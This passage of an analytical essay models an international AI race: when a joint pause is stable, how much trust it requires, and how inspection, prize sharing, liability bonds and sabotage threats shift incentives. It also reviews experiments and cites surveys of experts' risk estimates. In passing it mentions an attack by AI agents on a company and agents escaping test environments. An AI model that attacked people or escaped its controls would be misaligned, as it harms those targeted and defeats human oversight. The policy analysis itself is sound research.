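Estimates also change when people repeat them. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superintelligence, told TVW that the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey saw something like a 10% chance that AI "kills us all if we keep building it". The researchers' 10% also covered outcomes in which humanity survives but is disempowered, and AI Impacts did not ask them to assume that development continues. Scher's version sounds like an estimate of the risk from racing, which the survey did not measure.

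### Is perceived risk rising?

Roussel and colleagues argue that it is, and that a stable moratorium may therefore be closer than most people assume. They cite a March 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause and drew more than 30,000 signatures, and the statement on extinction two months later. They also cite American polls from 2023, in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about extinction and 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity. Their other evidence is President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the Bletchley Declaration, and the AI safety institutes that governments set up in 2023 and 2024.

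Most of this evidence covers a short period, and a single poll cannot show a change. US policy has also moved the other way since then. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and has preferred voluntary testing to an industry-wide mandate. The evidence also doesn't quite match the model, in which the perceived harm from losing control has to rise. People can come to think a catastrophe is more likely without thinking it would be any worse.

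AI Impacts provides better evidence because it asked the same question twice. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys, the median answer rose from 5% to 10%, but the mean rose by only about 2 points. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, and just over half of respondents in 2024 gave 10% or more, so a modest shift in the middle of the group could have doubled the median. Support for much slower progress rose from 5% to 9% over the same period.

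These answers predate the events of 2026, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most powerful models and another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt. The combined share is well above the 34% who preferred a slower pace in December 2024, but it is only weak evidence of a trend because Cybernews worded its question differently and asked far fewer people.

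The public warnings of September 2026 are also hard to interpret, because some of the people who spoke up after Coxon's resignation may have held the same views for years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano did report a change. He said that he now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*), but he did not estimate its probability.

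There is good evidence that AI researchers' risk estimates rose modestly before 2025, but much less evidence that leaders now see more added risk. A leader's estimate of the total risk can rise while their estimate of the added risk falls. For example, a leader who reads about AI agents escaping from their test environments may fear the race more, but may also conclude that a pause would now remove little of the danger.

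### Questions that would measure the threshold

An interviewer could ask ministers, senior officials and company heads the following questions in private, promising not to publish their names. The questions would need a fixed definition of catastrophe, such as an event caused by AI before 2040 that kills more than 10% of humanity or permanently ends human control over governments.

1. How likely is a catastrophe if both sides keep racing?
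2. How likely is it if your side races while the other pauses?
3. How likely is it if both sides stop training more capable systems for three years and keep their promise?
4. Suppose you can choose between a joint pause that carries no risk and a race that your side is sure to win unless a catastrophe happens. What is the highest risk at which you would still race?
5. If the other side kept racing whatever you did, is there a level of risk at which you would stop anyway?
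6. How do you think the other side's leaders would answer these questions?

The added risk to compare with the cooperation threshold is the respondent's answer about racing alone minus their answer about a joint pause. The choice between a safe pause and a risky win measures the threshold. That choice reflects how much the respondent values winning and fears catastrophe, so the interviewer does not have to ask for payoffs. Someone with the example's payoffs would answer 10%. A leader might expect a 20% risk from racing alone and 5% under a joint pause, and accept at most a 12% risk to be sure of winning. Racing alone would then add 15 points of risk, which is more than the leader would accept, so the leader should pause if the rival does.

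Many people would struggle to name the highest risk they would accept, so a pollster with a large group could describe the same joint pause to everyone but tell some that racing adds 2 points of risk, and others that it adds 5, 10 or 20. The typical respondent's threshold is the level at which support for the pause passes one half. There are too few presidents and chief executives to divide into groups, so an interviewer would have to ask each of them about several levels, preferably in random order so that the first number does not influence the rest.

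## Checking whether each side trusts the other to hold back

Mutual racing is still an equilibrium above the cooperation threshold, so perceived risk alone does not determine what the two sides will do. An analyst must also find out how likely each side thinks the other is to hold back.

### How much trust restraint requires

Required trust is the lowest probability of the rival holding back at which restraint is still the better choice. Let t be the probability that A gives to B holding back, and q the risk. Racing against a paused rival is worth 1 − 10q in the example, so above the threshold A gains 10q − 1 by holding back when B does too. If B races, A gets −9q by racing and −1 − 8q by holding back, so holding back costs it 1 − q. Restraint is better when

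t(10q − 1) > (1 − t)(1 − q).

Solving for t gives the required trust:

(1 − q)/(9q).

At a risk of 10%, A would have to be certain that B will hold back. The confidence A needs falls to about 63% at a risk of 15% and 44% at 20%. The next table also shows how these figures change if losing the race is worth more or less than the −1 in the example.

| Risk | Losing is worth 0 | Losing is worth −1 | Losing is worth −8 |
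|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 69% | 81% | 95% |
| 15% | 46% | 63% | 88% |
| 20% | 29% | 44% | 78% |
| 30% | 15% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 6% | 11% | 36% |

A racer who knows nothing about its rival might assume the rival is equally likely to race or hold back. In the example, the racer then holds back only if the risk is above 2/11, or about 18%, because only then is the required trust below 50%. Between 10% and 18%, mutual restraint is stable once it exists, but a side that gives the other even odds of holding back will race. Game theorists call an equilibrium risk-dominant if its strategy is the better choice against a rival equally likely to do either, so mutual racing is risk-dominant below 18% and mutual restraint is risk-dominant above it.

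Unlike the 10% threshold, the coin-flip figure depends on the payoff for losing. It is 14% if losing is worth 0 and 38% if losing is worth −8, almost as bad as catastrophe. Two governments can therefore agree that the risk is 25% and that a joint pause would be best, and still race because each dreads the other's victory. A more severe catastrophe lowers the figure. If catastrophe were worth −99 instead of −9, a side facing a coin flip would hold back at any risk above 2%.

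An interviewer could measure trust by adding a question to those in the previous section, asking how likely the other side would be to keep its promise if both sides agreed to pause for three years. The answer has to take into account what the other side expects. Suppose A sees a 20% risk and thinks that B does too, but that B gives A only a 30% chance of keeping the pause. That is less than the 44% trust B needs to pause, so A should expect B to race, even if B sincerely prefers a joint pause.

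### When neither side knows what the other believes

The analysis so far assumes that both sides know the risk and that each knows the other knows it. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation of their model, since governments may have private information. Economists have shown that even a little private doubt can make a large difference.

Suppose each side makes its own estimate of the risk, which can miss the true value by up to one percentage point in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. A side whose estimate is below 10% races whatever it expects of the other. A side that estimates 10.5% would hold back if it were at least 95% sure that its rival would too. But there is a 28% chance that the rival's estimate is below 10%, so this side can be at most 72% sure, and it races as well. A side that estimates 11% would need to be 90% sure. It knows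 that a rival with an estimate below 10.5% will race, and there is again a 28% chance of that, so it races too.

The same reasoning extends the racing range up to 18%. A side at the edge of the range thinks its rival is equally likely to be just above or just below that edge, so it sees a 50% chance that the rival will hold back. At a risk of 18% or more, that chance is high enough for it to hold back too. With perfect shared knowledge, restraint can be stable at any risk above 10%. With small private errors, it is not stable below 18%, even if both sides estimate 15% and would prefer to pause.

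Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme developed this argument in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993). They showed that when private errors are small, players in games with two stable outcomes end up at the risk-dominant one. Their proof requires one choice to be best at one end of the scale, whatever the rival does, and the opposite choice to be best at the other end. The example meets this condition only at the low end, where racing is best, because a side whose rival races does better to race at any risk below 100%. Racing at every estimate therefore remains an equilibrium. If each side would stop at a risk of, say, 95% even if its rival raced, the same reasoning would work downwards from there, and both would hold back at any estimate above 18%. So a unilateral threshold can make restraint more likely at moderate risks, even if it is much higher than any risk the leaders expect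 to face.

Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström studied doubt about the rival's motives in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004). Each of two states knows its own inclination to arm but not the other's. Both would almost certainly prefer that neither arms. But each faces a small chance that its rival would arm in any case, and under some conditions this makes both certain to arm. A state slightly less inclined to arm than such a rival arms out of fear of it, a state slightly less inclined than that one arms out of fear of both, and so on.

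The spread depends on leaders varying in how inclined they are to race. In the example at a 20% risk, A can tolerate a 56% chance that B will race whatever happens, provided that every other kind of B would certainly hold back. But a Chinese or American leader who mildly values dominance may be willing to pause with a rival who is certain to reciprocate and unwilling to pause with one who is only likely to. Baliga and Sjöström also found that if leaders who would race whatever happens are rare enough, non-binding talks before the decision can make an arms race very unlikely.

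Fudenberg and Koh bring the same kind of doubt into *Racing to Ruin*, where each firm decides when to stop for good and suspects that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops. When the danger is already high enough that each firm wants to stop at once if the other does, the outcome depends on how much they trust each other's rationality. If trust is low, both firms are certain to race until disaster comes. At intermediate trust, stopping at once and racing to disaster are both equilibria. At high trust, two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability of this falls roughly with the square of the odds that a rival is irrational, so cutting those odds tenfold cuts the probability about a hundredfold.

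### What inspection adds

Inspection reduces the trust each side needs because a side that discovers a breach in time can resume the race. Suppose B breaks a joint pause at a 20% risk, and inspectors discover the breach early enough for A to race on equal terms. A then gets −1.8 instead of −2.6. If inspectors have a 50% chance of discovering a breach in time, the required trust falls from 44% to 29%, and if they have a 90% chance, it falls to 7%.

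Inspection can also deter cheating below the cooperation threshold, where one side would gain by cheating if the other relied on trust alone. At a risk of 5%, B gains 0.5 from racing in secret but gets −0.45 if A finds out in time and races as well. B therefore does better to keep to the pause if the chance of timely discovery is above 53%. At a risk of 2%, the chance would have to be above 82%. With good enough inspectors, restraint can be stable at risks where it is unstable in the single-decision models.

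Fudenberg and Koh calculate how late a firm can discover its rival's secret racing before the agreed pace breaks down. In an extension of their pacing model, a firm's new system stays hidden inside the company for a fixed period, and it earns profits or creates danger only after it is deployed. A firm that secretly races gains no immediate profit, but it builds a lead that its rival can't erase, because both race at the same top speed once the rival finds out. A longer hidden period therefore weakens the threat that keeps both firms to the agreed pace.

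The result can be worked out for the values used earlier: α = 2, β = 1, safety progress at half the firms' top speed, a discount rate of 1.5 per year and a constant hazard of 0.8. For each unit of current profit, pacing together is worth 1. Racing in secret is worth

1.25 − 0.48e^(−0.8L)

where L is the delay in years. With no delay this is 0.77, so cheating does not pay. It reaches 1 when L is about 0.82, or ten months, by which time the cheater has a lasting lead equal to about five months of full-speed development. The next table repeats the calculation for other hazards.

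| Hazard per year | Longest delay at which firms can pace together |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.6 | 2.6 months |
| 0.7 | 5.6 months |
| 0.8 | 10 months |
| 0.9 | 17 months |
| 1 or more | any delay |

Because the assumed profits grow so fast, the exact number of months is less informative than how steeply the tolerable detection delay rises with perceived risk. Near the lower end of the risk range where pacing is possible, firms have to learn about each other's internal systems almost immediately, while near the upper end an annual inspection would be enough. Firms that see less danger therefore need better monitoring, but they are also less likely to pay for it.

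Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could commit to revealing internal progress before deployment, for example by having outside evaluators work inside the company. This would make pacing possible under more conditions but wouldn't guarantee it, because both firms racing is an equilibrium at every delay, including those at which they could pace together.

A firm may also need to prove that it has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then it keeps developing, which takes customers from the firm that stopped and keeps both at risk. If news travels too slowly, no firm gains by stopping first, and racing until disaster is an equilibrium. If news travels fast enough, every equilibrium ends with both firms stopping, though possibly late, because each would prefer the other to stop first. Under a further technical condition, the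 extra development caused by stopping late is at most proportional to the average delay in the news.

If firms have moderate trust in each other, learning slightly sooner that a rival has stopped can make mutual restraint harder. Each firm loses less by waiting for confirmation, so an equilibrium in which both stop at once can disappear. It returns once news is fast enough that a firm can stop first and expect its rival to follow almost immediately. Negotiators who can achieve only slightly better monitoring might therefore do better to have both sides stop on a fixed date than to let each respond to the other.

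### How long a verified pause can last

The time available to respond to a breach can shrink during a pause, even if neither side cheats. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a leader and a follower that both stop developing more capable systems while their stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up through a secret programme, because 81% of its progress at first comes from copying the leader, and copying helps less as the gap closes. More computing power would speed up that programme, so the follower could overtake in 8.6 months after a year of faithful compliance and in 5.7 months after two years, although the visible gap would not have changed.

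The paper combines this with an inspection game. The leader proposes an intensity of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both bear the cost of monitoring, and each then either pauses or advances in secret. If only one side cheats, inspectors discover it at a random time, at a rate that depends on the intensity of monitoring. If they do so before the cheater overtakes the other side, the other side can restart and restore an ordinary race. A joint pause is worth 2.5 to each side before the cost of monitoring, an unanswered breach is worth 3.2 to the cheater, a race is worth 1, and waiting while the other side advances is worth 0.6.

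These payoffs set two limits on monitoring. A side that cheats gains 0.7 if nobody stops it and loses 1.5 if somebody does, so deterring it requires at least a 32% chance (0.7/2.2) of discovery in time. Neither side will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from a joint pause over a race, which at the assumed price buys inspections that take 18 months on average to discover a breach. At the start of the pause, inspections that take 31 months on average are enough to deter cheating. As the time a cheater would need to overtake shrinks, inspections have to get faster. When that time falls to 6.9 months, 18.9 months into the pause, deterrence requires the fastest inspections both sides will pay for. After that, at least one side would rather race than pay for inspections that work.

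The date moves a lot when the assumptions change.

| Assumption | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main case | 18.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | it cannot begin |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower relies only on its own research | it cannot begin |

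The last row matters for two rivals who are close. A follower that copies the leader slows down as it catches up, but one that keeps pace through its own research doesn't, so there is less time to stop it. For two countries with equal capability and equal computing power, an agreement can start only if a cheater's lead must reach at least 6.9 months to be decisive. If the lead must reach 12 months, the agreement can hold until month 12.4.

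Monitoring can also deter a breach without reliably preventing one. At the minimum level of monitoring, a side that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time. At the start of the pause, even the most monitoring that both sides would pay for would have only about a 50% chance of discovering a breach in time. That is enough to deter a rival that calculates as the game assumes, but it would not reassure a government that suspects its rival of being Baliga and Sjöström's committed type.

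### Why a very high risk can weaken an agreement

Mutual restraint relies on the threat to restart the race, and a side will carry out that threat only if racing is better for it than waiting. In the main case, a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe. Restarting wins back a half share of control over the future, which is worth 1.2 given that full control is worth 4 and the chance of surviving is 60%. The country loses 0.8 by restarting, with 0.6 from extra development costs and 0.2 from extra danger to everything else it values. The gain exceeds the loss, so the threat is credible.

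The scenario that the paper takes its timetable from is far more dangerous, with an 80% chance of catastrophe if both sides race from the start. The half share of control is then worth only 0.4, less than the development costs alone. A leader that discovered a breach would do better to keep waiting. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. This is the game of Chicken, because a leader above its own unilateral threshold cannot credibly threaten to race, and a follower that expects the leader to give way gains by advancing.

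Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat to restart the race becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the main case's monitoring cost, the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. Before month 6.1, it depends on something other than that threat. If full-speed development by the leader alone carries a lower risk of 25%, the threat is credible from the first day. But the sides then gain so little from pausing that they would pay for adequate monitoring only until month 0.1, or until month 5.3 if it cost half as much.

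The running example does not have this problem, because racing there has no cost beyond the danger. If racing cost 0.1, a side would refuse to resume the race only at risks above 90%. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the cost of development is large compared with the value of a half share of control when the risk of extinction is high, and different payoffs would move or remove the opening date. The payoffs, the cost of monitoring and the risks are all assumptions, and the paper presents its dates as conditional on them.

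Its assumption that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader is more questionable. In the paper's own simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36-month pause before restarting would still reach the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. The time limit therefore applies to a rivalry in which even a temporary lead can be used to do lasting harm. If only the final result mattered, this follower's breach would not be decisive. The game also leaves out false alarms, which could end a pause that both sides were keeping, and renegotiation, which might extend one. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium after both sides have accepted the agreement, so even with inspection, each side still needs to expect the other to comply.

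### What people do in experiments

The models assume that each side works out its best choice correctly. Researchers have tested whether people do so in games where a group can avoid a shared loss only if enough of its members make a sacrifice.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the best-known version in 2008, as a simulation of dangerous climate change. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design. Each member of a six-person group received €40 and, in each of ten rounds, put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had not contributed. Otherwise, they lost that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group.

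Suppose every player has to contribute a fair share of €20. If the group reaches the €120 target, each player keeps €20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of €36 when the chance of loss is 10%, €20 when it is 50%, and €4 when it is 90%. The cooperation threshold is therefore 50%, and groups that contributed little at 10% chose sensibly. At 90%, the game is a stag hunt. Contributing nothing is also an equilibrium, because no player can reach €120 alone, but everyone prefers the equilibrium in which the group succeeds.

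Most groups failed, and even at a 90% chance of loss only about half reached the target. A simple lack of trust cannot explain this. Suppose a player at that risk chooses once whether to contribute €20 or nothing, and expects the other five either all to pay their share or all to pay nothing. That player should contribute if the chance that the others pay is above 11%. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that contributions did rise when the risk was high, but that most groups missed the target by a small margin, so they still faced the loss after paying most of the money needed to avoid it. Players seem to have accepted that the group had to act while leaving the last few euros to someone else.

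An agreement to slow down rather than stop could fail in the same way. Each rival might slow down a little less than it promised, hoping the other's caution would keep both safe. A full stop is easier to define and leaves less room for this.

Later experiments varied how much money players started with and what they could say to each other. *Resource heterogeneity* repeated the 90% version and also ran sessions in which players started with different sums, from €20 to €60. The burden was shared unfairly. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also found an unfair split, with poorer players contributing a disproportionate amount. Unequal rivals may therefore need to agree on who gives up what before either can count on the other. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* let players tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Outcomes improved, even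 in culturally mixed groups. Talking did not change the behaviour of people determined to contribute nothing, but it helped cooperative players carry on when the group was behind. This fits Baliga and Sjöström's result that talks help when committed opponents are rare.

In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty* (2012), Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested how uncertainty affects cooperation to avoid a disaster. When players knew exactly how much they had to contribute, fear of the disaster turned the game into a coordination problem, and groups usually succeeded. Uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made little difference. But when players did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed. A player who knows the threshold also knows that falling short will cause the disaster. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a wide range, contributing a little less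 raises the risk only slightly, so everybody contributes a little less. In a 2014 follow-up, they found that groups often still cooperated when the range was narrow, and almost always failed when it was wide.

This is a problem for an AI agreement that limits capabilities, because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before people lose control of it. In the pacing model, by contrast, both firms can see the safety level. Negotiators could still agree on a clear limit, such as a maximum amount of computing power for training. Both sides would then know when either had crossed it, even if neither knew exactly where the danger began.

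In the recent experiment *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, 338 people recruited online played an AI race in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. Every round, they chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency. The winner could then lose everything, and the chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

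Players often chose unsafe development even when the maximum risk was 90%, and about as often at 60% as at 90%. Their general attitude to risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices, but their opponent's behaviour did. If both players were level and one had just made a safe choice, an unsafe choice by the opponent in that round multiplied the odds of that player choosing unsafe development in the next round by about 1.8. Players who chose unsafe development in the first round were also more likely to choose it later, and players who had fallen behind tended to take more risks than those ahead.

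The researchers planned to test the effects of risk level and risk attitude. They found the effect of the opponent's behaviour only when exploring the data afterwards, so it needs an independent test. They also caution that each choice depends on the whole history of the game, so the figures do not isolate the effect of one unsafe move. Still, the pattern is consistent with people holding back only while their opponent does. If companies behave similarly, a single visible breach early in a pause could weaken restraint more than a slightly lower estimate of the risk would.

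The experiment does not show whether people cooperate to avoid a shared catastrophe, because only the winner risked a loss and that loss did not affect the opponent. The climate games do have a shared loss, but they have six players and nobody gains by coming first. None of these studies tests the situation the cooperation threshold describes, in which two rivals compete for a prize and risk a disaster that would strike both.

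The players also differ greatly from the decision-makers. People in experiments risk money they have just been given, decide within an hour or so, and answer to nobody. Governments and companies have advisers, inspectors and time to negotiate, and they may have years of experience with the same rival. That could make them more trustworthy or more suspicious than strangers online. The success rate of one half in the 90% game therefore can't be used to estimate the chance that the United States and China would keep to a pause. A difference between two versions of the same game is better evidence, because only one condition has changed. It can show, for example, that cooperation is harder when the danger point is uncertain, but not how much harder it would be between governments.

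A more direct test would use the payoffs of the running example. Pairs of players would choose between racing and holding back at risks of 5%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 30%, where a catastrophe wipes out both players' money. Before choosing, each player would estimate how likely the other is to hold back. If most players switched to restraint just above 10%, trust would be a smaller obstacle than the theory suggests. If they switched near 18%, they would be acting as if the other player were equally likely to race or hold back.

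## What would move the threshold

Rivals who see too little danger to stop can cross the cooperation threshold in two ways. They can come to see more danger, perhaps because researchers show how AI systems fail or because a limited disaster frightens them. Or their payoffs can change so that a smaller danger is enough to make them stop. Only a change in payoffs lowers the threshold itself, and it can also help rivals already above the threshold by reducing the trust each needs in the other.

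Tan expects a limited disaster alone to have little effect, because it would raise the loss both sides fear by the same amount and leave the prize for going first as large as before. A side that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's might even speed up.

### Sharing the winner's gains

A windfall clause is a promise, made in advance, that whoever wins will hand over part of the gains. Tan calculates how large the loser's share must be before neither side deploys AGI too early. Too early means before the AGI is worth more than its cost plus the expected losses of both sides. The share is

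S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

where π is the chance that the AGI is safe, D the loss to each side from a catastrophe and I the investment. With an 80% chance of safety, a loss of 9 and an investment of 0.1, the loser must get 49%. A worse catastrophe pushes the share closer to one half but never past it. Only a very large investment lowers it much: if I were 1.8, a third would be enough.

If the winner in the running example gives the loser 0.5, winning is worth 0.5 and losing is worth −0.5. Racing against a paused rival is then worth 0.5(1 − q) − 9q at a risk of q, and the cooperation threshold falls from 10% to about 5%. At a risk of 20%, the required trust falls from 44% to 22%. If the winner gives 1, winning and losing are both worth 0, and any risk makes a pause better.

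However, the winner may not share its gains, and nobody could force it to if AGI brings the dominance that supporters of racing expect. A racer that plans to keep everything still gets a payoff of 1 from winning, so its threshold stays at 10%.

Sharing would not move the threshold if the loser gained 0.5 at no cost to the winner, for example through free access to new medicines, because a side racing against a paused rival cannot lose. The trust required at a 20% risk would fall only to 38%. Below a risk of about 2.7%, both sides would then prefer a race to a pause, because winning would help a side more than losing would hurt it.

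### Charging the racer for the danger

In Tan's model, a penalty that falls only on the leader does not cancel out, unlike the shared loss from a catastrophe. Tan finds that the leader waits as long as the two sides together would want if the penalty for an unsafe AGI is at least twice each side's loss from a catastrophe, or 18 in the example.

No court could collect this penalty after an extinction. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit the money before deployment, in an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond, and lose it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. But Tan's formula charges the penalty only when the AGI turns out to be unsafe. If a developer is certain to lose the deposit, a much smaller sum has the same effect. With a 20% chance of failure, 3.6 would be enough instead of 18. If the AGI is worth only 1 and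 the investment is 0.1, each side would rather let the other go first once the certain forfeit exceeds 0.7.

In the running example, a bond of 0.5 that a side loses if it races at all lowers the cooperation threshold to 5%. It also creates a unilateral threshold of 50%, because above that risk the bond is worth more than the chance of winning safely. At a risk of 20%, the required trust falls to 17%.

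Tan concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, though smaller deposits would still help. Tan sees the scheme as most useful for disasters that people survive. It would also deter the worst disasters, the argument goes, because both kinds come from the same failure to control the system and developers cannot tell in advance which kind they are risking.

The size of the bond matters less than who would hold it. A government can make a company post a bond, and a company mostly wants money, so the loss can outweigh the gain from winning. Two rival governments would need a custodian whom the winner could not overrule, and a bond equal to half the value a state places on victory may be more than any state would hand over. Tan also warns that a side expecting to lose its independence if it comes second might accept forfeiting the money in exchange for dominance,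 and therefore recommends combining liability with prize sharing.

### Trading technology for restraint

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons used another kind of incentive. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary draft named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager (2022) ask whether a leader in AI could make the same bargain with a state that is behind.

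In their model, two states make discoveries by chance. Each new technology can fail and harm both states. It takes an unknown number of discoveries to reach a transformative AI, which rewards the first state to get there and penalises the other. Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research, and whenever the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, the race resumes.

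The bargain depends on the size of the gap between leader and laggard. In one of Stafford and Trager's calculations, a laggard one discovery behind prefers to race and a leader three or more discoveries ahead prefers not to share, so the bargain works only at a gap of two. Higher stakes can help, because when Stafford and Trager reduce the penalty for losing from 4 to 1, the leader no longer fears the race enough to share at any gap.

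Paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail in cases where sharing technology works. The leader would pull further ahead while paying and eventually have no reason to continue. The laggard foresees this and would resume racing while it still had a chance, so the leader doesn't start paying. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to be a threat, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. Stafford and Trager also find cases in which the bargain survives even if the leader cannot see the laggard's secret research, for example when transformative AI is still far off.

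The nuclear treaty fits parts of this account. The first American and Soviet drafts only banned the spread of weapons. Several states that could have built a bomb within a decade objected, and the final text guaranteed access to peaceful technology. About 40 countries could develop nuclear weapons but only nine have, though alliances also contributed to this. The historical evidence is mixed. Some studies that Stafford and Trager cite found that states receiving civilian help were more likely to seek and acquire weapons, though one of them also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

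AI makes that problem worse because useful systems are closely related to dangerous ones. A laggard that receives the useful systems could break out sooner, leaving inspectors less time to notice.

The bargain also differs from mutual restraint because the leader keeps going. Stafford and Trager's model includes accidents along the way, but no risk of catastrophe from reaching transformative AI. If the main danger comes from the final system, most of it may remain after one of two racers drops out. The bargain also doesn't always benefit both sides. Suppose a laggard in the running example would win one race in ten. If no catastrophe follows, it loses 0.2 by dropping out, and the leader gains the same amount. Both benefit only if the shared technology is worth more to the laggard than the leader loses by sharing it, or if a second racer adds danger.

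Rivals could instead share safe applications with each other while both pause. If that made a joint pause worth 0.2 to each side instead of 0, the cooperation threshold would fall to 8%, and the trust required at a 20% risk would fall to 40%.

### Threatening to disable a rival's project

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a threat instead of a payment. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, they argue that states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI. They call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from covert interference with model training, through open cyberattacks, to physical attacks on data centres.

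Suppose that in the example a side that pauses has a 50% chance of disabling its rival's project, and that success leaves both sides as they would be in a joint pause. This halves the value of racing alone but doesn't change its sign, so the cooperation threshold stays at 10%. The threat does reduce the need for trust. At a risk of 20%, a side that pauses while its rival races now gets −1.3 instead of −2.6, which is better than the −1.8 it would get by racing too. At that risk, a side can pause without trusting its rival if the chance of successful sabotage is above 31%.

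Sabotage could also start a war. If every attempt carried a 2% chance of a war as bad as catastrophe, the cooperation threshold would fall to about 6%. With a 5% chance of war, it would fall to 0.5%, because the prospect of war would cancel almost all of the gain from winning. But the same danger makes a side less willing to carry out the threat. If a side saw a 20% risk of catastrophe from racing, it would still rather join the race than attack if it thought an attack had more than a 6.5% chance of starting a war. Its rival could work this out and would no longer be deterred.

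Critics doubt that the attacks would succeed often enough. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND researcher argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit the other's AI effort hard enough without nuclear weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on a few large data centres, so sabotage would slow AI development without stopping it. They also expect defences against cyberattacks to improve. If covert methods stop working, missiles would be the only option left.

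A state also has to know when to attack. According to AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. An attack that comes too late fails, and one based on a mistake could start a war over a harmless data centre. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* identifies the underlying assumption that there is some level of progress others can detect and interrupt before anyone builds smarter-than-human systems.

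In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead into permanent superiority. They expect states to be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone recommends it, and they see the practical task as turning that temptation into a stable deterrent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum partly agree. They think deterrence might buy time, and they note that an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, but they cannot say which danger is greater.

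Root gives a reason to doubt that the temptation to sabotage a rival would deter it from racing. Mutual sabotage is already the equilibrium in Root's basic model, and decisive new weapons, repeated play and the option of a first strike all make the rivalry worse. If B expects the same sabotage whether it races or pauses, the threat gives it no reason to pause. So a believable promise not to attack a country that pauses is as important to the proposal as the ability to attack.

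### How many racers there are and what they know

Some conditions that nobody sets as policy affect restraint. The starting point for studying them is the 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* restates. In the model, each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability of avoiding disaster if it wins. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

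If teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake by choosing a safety level lower than the leader's by just over Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between them. The second team does better by overtaking when s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can stay ahead only with a safety level of at most Δ/e. At the highest enmity, where e is 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and so accepts a 70% risk of disaster.

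The next table gives the average risk if e is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly over a range as wide as the safety scale.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, even its own | Everybody knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

More teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer together. Knowing rivals' positions also makes it more dangerous on average, because a leader who learns that a rival is close cuts safety sharply. Lower enmity reduces the danger, and sharing the winner's gains is one way to lower enmity. At an enmity of 0.5, two fully informed teams face a 42% risk instead of 67%.

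*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that trade safety against performance in developing a dangerous military technology. In the model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance brings a much larger chance of victory. Similarly, the cooperation threshold in the running example roughly halves if a side that pauses alone keeps a one-in-four chance of winning.

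Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that states compete less when they learn that their capabilities are far apart, and harder when they learn that they are close. Inspectors who monitor a pause could therefore make it less stable if they revealed that a rival thought to be years behind was nearly level. Publishing whether each side keeps to an agreed limit, but not how capable its systems are, would avoid some of this risk.

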